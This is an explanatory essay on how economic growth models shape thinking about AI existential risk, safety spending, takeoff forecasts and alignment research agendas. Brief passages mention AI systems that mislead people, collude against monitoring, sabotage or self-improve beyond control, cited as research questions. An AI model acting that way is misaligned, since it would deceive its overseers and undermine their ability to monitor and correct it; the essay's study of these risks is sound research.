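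Other people have doubted that greater wealth would make humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, a commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and will do so however much they consume. A recent model of competition between AI companies also suggests that getting richer doesn't automatically produce more caution. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, companies race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

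A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised a different objection. If risk is low today and the peak is very high, it might be better never to climb the "risk mountain". Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.01% a year and getting past the peak carries a 30% risk. It would then take more than 3,500 years of standing still to accumulate the same risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that standing still forever would be fatal, but a ten-year pause in this example adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it makes the peak even slightly safer.

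### How long to keep using a dangerous AI

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applied the same reasoning to AI and found a simple rule for how long people should use it. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), models an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year people use it, but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. When people switch it off, consumption stays at the level it has reached and the danger ends.

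Write u(c) for the well-being a person gets from a year with consumption c, and u′(c) for the gain from a little more consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × u′(c) × c a year. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c) a year. Both last forever, so the length of the future cancels out, as does the number of people. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as δ × u(c) is at most g × u′(c) × c. Dividing by u′(c) × c gives

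δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and average annual consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If the AI produces 10% growth and δ is 1%, running it for another year gains 10% of consumption and loses the equivalent of 6%. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12%, and people should switch the AI off at once.

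As consumption rises, so does v, and under the rule, people stop when v reaches 10. With log utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when that factor is e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 33%. With γ = 2, v rises much faster and reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is only 57% higher and the chance of extinction over the period is 4%.

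The table shows how sensitive the answers are. Jones calculates the cases with a δ of 1% and 2%, and the same formulas give the others.

| Yearly risk δ | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 1.2 million times the consumption, 50% extinction risk | 11 years, 3 times the consumption, 5% risk |
| 1% | 40 years, 55 times, 33% | 4.5 years, 1.57 times, 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 1.9 times, 10% | 11 months, 1.1 times, 1% |
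| 2% | stop at once | stop at once |

In Jones's model with log utility, halving the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% raises the total risk people should accept to 50%, because they use the safer AI for much longer. Jones considers some implications of log utility unappealing, and notes that most economists working on such questions prefer a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, above log utility's value of 1.

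The rule also implies different acceptable risks for rich and poor people. With γ = 2, someone at average US consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and should accept up to 4%. The model has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out this conflict.

The most important input is the yearly existential risk, δ, which stands in for everything alignment researchers work on. Raising δ from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from using the AI for 40 years to not using it at all, and Jones says both values are "completely made up". The model doesn't determine which value is right, and it doesn't let people lower δ before they switch the AI on. Jones acknowledges that investment in safety might make it best to wait.

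In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which stopping technological progress carries no risk. If the world already has dangerous technology, some of the risk remains after people switch the AI off, and further progress might reduce that risk. This strengthens the case for using AI only to the extent that AI reduces the other dangers.

### Longer lives and the value of waiting

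In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. In one case AI raises growth to 10% a year, and in the other it makes consumption infinite immediately.

| Highest one-time risk worth taking | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
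|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. On Jones's scale, average well-being in the United States today is 6 and the maximum is 7, so infinite consumption can make life at most one-sixth better.

Longer lives change the result greatly. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people don't tire of extra years as they do of extra consumption. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. People should then accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the longer lives, even if they gain nothing else.

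Concern for future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises to 91% if it does, because future people would also live longer and the model counts all of their extra years. The rise is partly due to the assumption that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that with constant births and doubled lifespans, a risk of up to 50% is still justified, but only for someone who cares about total well-being and would accept any gamble that raises the expected total.

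These figures assume that people must take the gamble now or give up the longer lives forever. If they could wait ten years and halve the risk, taking a 25% chance of extinction today would look reckless. Tom Houlden (2024), who later worked on Forethought's takeoff forecast, examined the option to wait in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*.

Houlden first allows the economy to grow at 2% a year when the AI is off, which makes the risk of using the AI less worth taking. With nearly logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to use an AI that produces 10% growth falls from 37 years to 15. In one other case, there is no longer any reason to use the AI. Ordinary growth makes less difference if the AI produces 30% growth.

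Houlden then adds a pause. In the main example, AI raises growth to 30%, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if people still value extra consumption when they are already rich, and either they discount the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27% more valuable. In other cases, it lowers the value by around 0.4% because it delays the benefits of AI.

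When Houlden used the model to find the best length for a pause, the original results suggested that pausing was seldom worthwhile. One exception was a 13-year pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had sometimes selected a pause length that was better than similar lengths but not the best overall. This matters because a short pause can do harm even when a long one would do good. With the corrected code, pausing was optimal in more cases. Houlden kept the original table in the post, so readers who look only at that will get too negative a view of pauses.

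Houlden also assumes that the risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Alignment research is meant to produce this reduction, but the rate is as much a guess as the original δ.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and looks for the best amount to spend on safety. Someone with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. If humanity survives, the person enjoys a future with value V, after discounting. The aim is to maximize

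u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

where δ(x) is now a one-time risk that falls as spending rises. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much for safety as for consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, again in years of consumption, is roughly 180, since US agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is about $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so safety should get almost 1.8% of income.

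The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with two others. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% extinction risk, and that spending all of GDP on safety for one year would remove a share ξ = 0.5 of that half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
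|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Some value for future generations | 29.5% |

Spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective. If it barely works, the money does little good, and if it works very well, society needs less of it.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations but zero in 33%, mainly because the risk was very low or money could do little about it. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. In the baseline, spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is 0.1%, or if ξ is a fifth of its assumed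 value.

Jones compares these amounts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost almost 4% of GDP by reducing activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid such a risk, though Jones concedes that it doesn't establish whether the sacrifice was the right size.

Spending 15.8% of income each year for ten years would also cost more than it is worth at the value of life Jones uses. It would cost 158% of one year's income and remove only two-thirds of the removable half of the risk. By Jones's calculation, removing that entire half would be worth about 60% of one year's income. The equation seems to count the effect of the spending over all ten years but the cost only once.

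If the cost also counts for ten years, optimal spending in the same model is zero at a risk of 1%, 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. There is still a case for spending, because in a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Giving some weight to future generations, as in the last row of the table, also justifies spending about 5% of GDP at a risk of 1%. But the claim that purely selfish people should spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk looks wrong unless safety spending is much more effective than Jones assumes.

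That makes ξ even more important, but there is almost no evidence about it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think the estimate leaves out a lot. One percent of US GDP is close to $300 billion. Even if someone had measured what alignment research achieves with its present budget, the effect of a budget thousands of times larger would be hard to predict.

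Jones also mentions a broader framework by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who in 2025 compared scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance. They conclude that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. This is plausible given the size of the possible loss, but that size doesn't show how much of the loss a given investment would prevent.

### A model in which safety research lowers the risk

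A paper from November 2026 treats safety research in more detail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later system:

hazard rate = (danger of running the current AI + danger of advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

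Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger, so Gan can calculate how long a company needs to make a given AI acceptably safe. Earlier models didn't allow this calculation.

The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The company normally uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, and each month of this research reduces all later danger by 8.3%. Using all of its computing power for safety research multiplies the input by 20 but makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

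Gan then supposes that a regulator promises to keep the danger below about 4.9% a month and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months, since a longer delay could let a rival catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from just running the final AI would be 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes nearly six halvings, at 2.9 months each if the company does only safety research, or about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

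Spending the first year entirely on safety is one policy that does keep them, provided productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Even at the 69% level, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

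Waiting works so well partly because the early systems aren't very dangerous. If takeoff runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in its last three months, so a year's delay at the start adds little risk and leaves time to prepare for those months.

Gan says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The 8.3% a month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as equivalent to a year of extra safety research at the normal rate. The model therefore can't be evidence that such research works, but it is useful for showing how productive the research would have to be before a regulator could safely promise limits on both risk and delay.

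The main version also assumes that knowledge carries over perfectly, so a method that halves the danger of an AI programmer also halves the danger of an AI that outperforms every human expert. Gan finds that the promises become harder to guarantee if some of the knowledge loses its value as AI becomes more capable. That could easily happen with human feedback once AI does work that people can't check.

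## How the models reached funders, forecasters and AI companies

Gan took the key numbers for a model of safety research from the AI Futures Project, which had earlier taken its equations from growth economists. People who study growth and people who worry about AI have been borrowing from each other for more than 25 years. They started on mailing lists and blogs, then met through a large foundation, and by 2026 two leading growth economists were writing for an AI company. Acknowledgements and funding statements make it fairly easy to trace who read whom, but showing that a growth model changed anyone's decisions is much harder.

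### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Kremer had described human history as one long acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) instead divided it into a few periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last.

| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |
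| Next mode, if it speeds growth up as much as earlier ones did | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Industrial growth seemed to be heading toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the economy was then doubling about every 15 years. The doubling time had fallen by a factor of about 246 when farming replaced hunting, and about 144 when industry replaced farming. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

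These figures are far less precise than they look. When Hanson added the growth modes together instead of letting them interact, the same history gave possible doubling times between 0.05 and 4 years. Both versions relied on only three or four past transitions. David Roodman later replicated the paper and traced one of its results to the limited numerical precision of the curve-fitting, as Tamay Besiroglu recounts in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

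The paper's first readers outside economics already expected radical technological change. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for such people, that the paper basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson argued with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Much of the argument was about method. In a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson said that the concepts he relied on most came from research on economic growth. He trusted them because hundreds of researchers had tested them against data for decades, and he considered Yudkowsky's concepts new and untested.

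Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's growth model of machine intelligence left out minds that think faster than people. Simple growth models treat labor as a single quantity, so having a hundred times as many researchers counts the same as having researchers who think a hundred times as fast. But managers of software projects know that adding people to a project helps much less than adding time.

Yudkowsky was right about the gap, but growth theory could fill it. Forethought's 2025 forecast counts the two separately and gives faster thinking the larger effect. Hanson still defended the general point, arguing in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again* that until people see AI substantially improving itself, established concepts should shape how they think about it. Since METR's findings at Anthropic, such self-improvement seems less remote.

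By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved closer to economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called the main unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its abilities to improve itself. He compared it to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

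In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If all of them had appeared immediately, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on whether k is above 1. The takeoff models have a similar threshold at r = 1, though forecasters derived it from Jones's equation, not from Yudkowsky's comparison.

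Yudkowsky thought the problem looked "more like existing economics than existing problems in physics or computer science". He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did some of the earliest technical work on AI safety. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) listed the question among the open problems in the institute's research program. In the announcement, Yudkowsky said he hoped that economists or "economically literate modelers" would work on it. The first people to work on it at any scale were employed by a grantmaker.

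### Open Philanthropy and the groups around it

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds areas as different as farm animal welfare and AI safety, so it has to compare them. David Roodman, who replicated Hanson's paper, was one of its researchers. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he presented long-run growth as part of the thinking behind the foundation's priorities and credited Kremer and Hanson as influences.

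A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that Hanson and the other earlier researchers, except Kremer, had not set out an explicit statistical model. Roodman wrote an equation in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random events such as plagues and wars can disrupt it. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and ran it forward thousands of times. The median run reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson's 2021 report discussed this date.

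Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each period from earlier data alone. It badly underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, when industry was taking off, and overestimated growth at all four dates since 1990, where the data are most reliable. Roodman did not treat 2047 as a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model projected a collapse instead of an explosion. He concluded that the world economy is unstable and its possible futures vary widely, so funders should try to make the bad ones less likely. The evidence supports this vaguer conclusion much better than it supports a specific date.

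Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, prompted Davidson's investigation of explosive growth. Karnofsky's blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to ask whether growth could jump to a still faster mode. In Davidson's report, Open Philanthropy explained that an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive "helps us prioritize between our cause areas". Davidson was about 75% confident that semi-endogenous theory explains recent steady growth.

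The report's acknowledgements show how many of the people discussed here already knew each other's work. Charles Jones commented on the report, and Anton Korinek, Philip Trammell and Carl Shulman reviewed drafts in depth. Shulman had written guest posts for the 2008 debate. Luke Muehlhauser, who by 2026 managed Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, also commented.

Open Philanthropy also funded work at other organizations. Erdil and Besiroglu thank it for supporting their 2023 review for Epoch AI, and they thank Davidson, Shulman and Korinek for feedback. By January 2026, Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts the 2021 report had examined, both sat on Epoch's board. These ties don't make the review wrong, but they do mean that when Epoch and Open Philanthropy both conclude that explosive growth is plausible, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two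 groups were unconnected.

The University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good, was another meeting place. It published early versions of Trammell and Korinek's review and of Aschenbrenner's paper on growth and existential risk. Davidson later moved to Forethought, and in 2026 he and his colleague Tom Houlden set out their condition for explosive growth with two academic economists, Basil Halperin and Korinek, who had reviewed Davidson's drafts in 2021.

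### Why most economists stayed away, and what changed

A few growth economists had taken the subject seriously early on. Aghion, Jones and Jones presented their analysis of automated research, including the possibility of a singularity, at a 2017 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main research network for American economists. But Korinek said in an interview with Tim Sablik (2025), published as *Anton Korinek*, that "up until very recently, almost nobody took this possibility seriously."

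On Hear This Idea, Besiroglu suggested several reasons why economists dismissed grand claims about AI. They refused to suppose, even for the sake of argument, that AI could do most human work, and they analyzed the language models of the day as if no better ones would follow. They had often been right to dismiss such claims about earlier technologies. They also treated steady growth of 2–3% almost as a law of nature, and preferred to predict the direction of an effect rather than its size. Besiroglu thought that seeing a much more powerful AI might be one of the few things that would change their minds.

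Korinek's explanation is similar. Economists have spent two centuries refuting the "lump of labor" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work and machines use it up, so they find it difficult to accept that a new technology might cause lasting unemployment. An Econlib post about the 2008 debate gives some idea of the general attitude. Its writer agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually if at all, but was surprised that Hanson considered it plausible.

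Besiroglu and Korinek were both trying to win their colleagues over, and their explanations of scepticism don't fit every sceptic. Moll and Imas, and Jones and Tonetti, have engaged with the hypothetical by modeling very capable AI, and they still expect much slower growth than AI optimists do.

In September 2025 the NBER held a conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the organizers asked participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist, and work out what this would mean for their own specialty. Korinek credits the NBER with making the subject respectable. Rapid progress in AI must have helped too, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

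The conference produced sixteen papers, on subjects from tax and market competition to finding meaning without work. In one, Benjamin Jones argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Only the last paper, Charles Jones's calculation of how much to spend on safety, is mainly about existential risk. The NBER doesn't allow policy recommendations, so the volume offers frameworks instead. Even so, Agrawal and colleagues say Charles Jones's paper gives policymakers a rigorous justification for large safety investments, and they repeat its baseline of about 16% of GDP a year, despite the apparent error in how it counts costs.

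More economists now study transformative AI, but they mostly study how it would affect the economy if it worked as intended. Korinek told Sablik that society should spend money on preventing catastrophe, and that Jones's numbers were a reason to spend more. He said "I hope somebody's thinking about" some of the worst existential risks, but he prefers to work on scenarios where he can make a difference.

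### Growth economists at Anthropic

Korinek was already on Anthropic's economic advisory council at the time of that interview. A year later, the Anthropic Institute released *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper with Korinek and Charles Jones as its first two authors. The paper follows the US economy to 2030 in three scenarios, without estimating how likely any of them is.

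| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth | Workers' share of income in 2030 (60% today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | less than half a point faster by 2030 | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | about twice the normal rate | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 15% a year by 2030 | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed in 2030. Those who still have jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while other workers earn 34% more. Electricians and nurses do well because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics, so people still have to do physical work.

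Takeoff models calculate how fast AI improves, whereas this model assumes a path for AI and calculates the effects on jobs, wages and output. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model can't show whether AI can do so.

The model includes semi-endogenous growth, but this has surprisingly little effect. Suppose technology normally improves by 1.3% a year and AI raises research effort by 20%. With λ = 1, technology then improves by about 1.56% a year, which makes it only about 1% better after four years than it would have been without AI. In the paper, faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, because physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. They note that their model leaves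 out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the explosive growth in the paper Korinek wrote with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden.

They do use the takeoff literature for comparison, citing Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE and *AI 2027* to show that other people have imagined something like their extreme scenario. Jones is thus citing three works that forecasters built or improved using his equation.

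The paper leaves out catastrophic risk, though it says that such risks could matter in any of the scenarios. Anthropic's public page also mentions the omission, putting "possible catastrophic risks" at the end of a list that includes business cycles and policy responses. Leaving them out is reasonable in a model of the job market, but it means the extreme scenario assumes that self-improving AI stays under control for as long as the model runs. Jones had spent years calculating how much growth is worth giving up to avoid extinction, but none of that work appears in the scenarios.

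Anthropic says the model will help it choose which research to fund on labor market disruption and will inform its policy proposals on sharing the gains from AI. Anthropic doesn't mention decisions about safety or how fast to develop AI. The economists who read a draft included Daron Acemoglu, Benjamin Moll, Christopher Tonetti and Tom Cunningham. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

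### Which decisions the models changed

Growth economics has changed how forecasters work, by their own account. Davidson said semi-endogenous theory was very important to the Full Takeoff Model, and the AI Futures Project said it changed its forecast dates partly because it had mishandled diminishing returns.

The effect of growth models on funding is less clear. They can't explain why Open Philanthropy first chose to work on AI risk, because AI safety was already among the priorities Roodman listed in 2020. Davidson's report tested a view the foundation already held, and a negative result would have weakened part of the case for spending on AI. The actual result probably made the foundation more confident, but nobody has published what it would have done otherwise.

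Later evidence is somewhat better. Epoch AI's report on 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker, as saying that AI timelines are a "key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking strategy, and that Epoch's reports often supply the numbers for the funder's timelines analysis. He doesn't name a grant that this research changed, though, and much of Epoch's output is data on chips, spending and benchmarks that has little to do with growth theory. The grants that most clearly depended on an interest in growth economics are those that funded research in it, such as the grant for Epoch's review.

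The same caution applies to AI companies. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that a method the two organizations developed together supports "a wide variety of decision-making" at the company. But that method combines scores from different benchmarks to compare models' capabilities, which doesn't require an idea production function.

Jones's spending formula has mostly served people who already believed AI safety was underfunded. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, used it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The post compares Jones's figures with global spending on AI safety, which was just over $100 million in 2024, and argues that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more. Impatient_Longtermist admits that this conclusion will surprise few readers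 of the forum, and values Jones's paper largely because mainstream economics can give the cause legitimacy with policymakers.

The one critical reply questioned whether the formula could guide donors. Jones values an American life at $10 million, but the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. A donor would need a further reason to choose AI safety, such as concern for future generations. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for governments, which routinely value their own citizens' lives this way. That is a fair defence, but there is no sign yet that any government has used the formula to set a budget.

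Models of takeoff had made some people feel urgency for years, since a takeoff that lasts months leaves little time to react. But the sharp rise in November 2026 followed METR's measurement at Anthropic. Cotra then used growth economics to work out what a doubled pace implied. This made the finding easier to interpret and perhaps more alarming, but the new information came from Anthropic's data.

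Takeoff forecasts might also lead people to favor limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But a company or a government can propose such a limit without an estimate of r. The idea of AI that rapidly improves itself also predates these models. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thirty years before Jones published his equation.

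## What technical alignment research has used from these models

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, also defined takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. In a 2018 essay, he called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the economy would grow roughly six times as fast as it does today.

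Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people would build somewhat weaker AI before overwhelmingly powerful AI, and the weaker AI would already transform the economy. The speed of takeoff matters to alignment researchers because a slow one would let them watch less dangerous systems misbehave and improve their methods before the stakes rise, while in a fast one they may need a method that works the first time. Critics replied that people could lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe before GDP had risen much, which would make GDP a poor guide to how much time is left.

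The definition uses a unit of measurement from growth economics but none of its equations. Alignment researchers could go further by building a growth model into their methods, much as reward models already include a formula that economists use to describe consumers' choices. They could also rely on growth models for an assumption about how fast AI will improve, or use them to decide which research to do first. Research agendas are a good place to look for these uses because they set out what researchers plan to do and often why.

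### Jones's equation in Google DeepMind's safety plan

One major agenda explicitly uses growth economics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of the plan's core assumptions, based on "research on economic growth models", is that automated research could set off an accelerating feedback loop.

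They write out Jones's 1995 equation, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and derive the same condition that takeoff forecasters use, that r must be above 1. They note that the calculation overstates growth by ignoring the need for experiments and understates it by ignoring new chips. Their references include Hanson, Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, Trammell and Korinek, and GATE, so at least one alignment team knows of much of the work connecting growth theory to takeoff forecasts.

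Shah and colleagues are cautious about the evidence, concluding only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for. They cite the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away, alongside models that allow it much sooner. Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. In a survey, AI researchers gave a median 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

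The assumption affects the plan in two ways. If progress accelerates, people will have little time to notice problems and respond, so AI may have to do more of the safety work. The assumption also strengthens the case for an "anytime" approach, which concentrates on safety measures that the company could quickly apply to the systems it already trains, though the main argument for that approach is that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

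The safety methods themselves don't use the equation. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to help people judge the work of more capable AI, to search for situations in which a trained system might fail, and to monitor systems in case training has failed. None of this requires a value for r. Even the planning assumption doesn't depend on a precise value. A central estimate of 0.8 would probably lead to the same plan as one of 1.9, as long as the uncertainty was wide enough to leave acceleration plausible.

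### What other agendas ask for

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, lists problems that the company's alignment researchers would like other people to work on. The researchers expect their work to matter in a world that AI has "radically transformed", but they don't use a growth model to say how quickly this might happen. Their questions are about the AI systems themselves, such as when people can trust a model's written reasoning, whether one AI can reliably monitor another, and how to train a system clever enough to exploit its supervisors' mistakes. They also want better measures of AI capabilities, partly because experts disagree about where AI development is heading.

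The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asks for help from economists. Its funding programme, described in *The Alignment Project*, offers grants of up to £1 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says the programme aims to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The table summarizes the four topics in the economics section, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

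| Topic | Example of a question for alignment |
|---|---|
| Information design | How can people get useful information from an AI that is trying to mislead them? |
| Mechanism design | Which rules still work if the AI has abilities nobody anticipated? |
| Bounded rationality | How will an AI behave if it reasons very well but has limited computing power? |
| Open-source game theory | Will AI systems that can read each other's code collude, for example against a monitoring system? |

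One of the problems shows how economics can become part of an alignment method. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when an employer doesn't know everything an employee could do, the employer gets the best guarantee by paying the employee a fixed share of the output. But the proof assumes that the employee can't do severe damage, such as by sabotaging the company. People worry that an advanced AI could do such damage, so UK AISI wants someone to find the best arrangement when sabotage is possible.

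Growth theory is not among the four topics. In a separate agenda, UK AISI's alignment team asks for complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. The programme has no newer edition to compare, because UK AISI closed applications and thought it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The widest survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, sorts about 800 links into more than 70 research agendas. None of the agendas is about growth models. The review lists 12 outputs on theory for aligning several AI systems at once, much of which uses game theory, and 44 on sparse coding, a technique for finding understandable concepts inside a model.

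This is weaker evidence of absence than it looks. The reviewers deliberately left out strategy and policy, where growth models are most likely to appear. They spent only about two hours on each agenda, and a reader reported that one entry listed works that don't seem to exist. They also thank Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought for their help, so the two groups do talk to each other.

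Counting citations has similar problems. A researcher may have absorbed an assumption about takeoff from *AI 2027* without citing a growth economist. Another may cite a growth model in an introduction and then run the same experiments they would have run anyway. Still, all of these agendas describe their methods in some detail, and none of those methods uses a growth model. Alignment research therefore ignores growth economics in its methods, though at least Google DeepMind takes it into account in planning.

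### Learning from one model to the next

Much alignment research relies on testing a method on today's systems, fixing what goes wrong and testing it again on the next generation. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. If so, each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, and problems should appear while they are still manageable. Occasional surprises are acceptable if they are small and affect only a few abilities.

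Shah and colleagues do not assume that progress will be gradual over calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, capabilities could rise sharply in a short period without any single step being larger than before, because research effort would also have risen sharply. They argue that such a jump would look more ordinary if safety researchers counted the labor spent preparing for it, including labor by AI systems.

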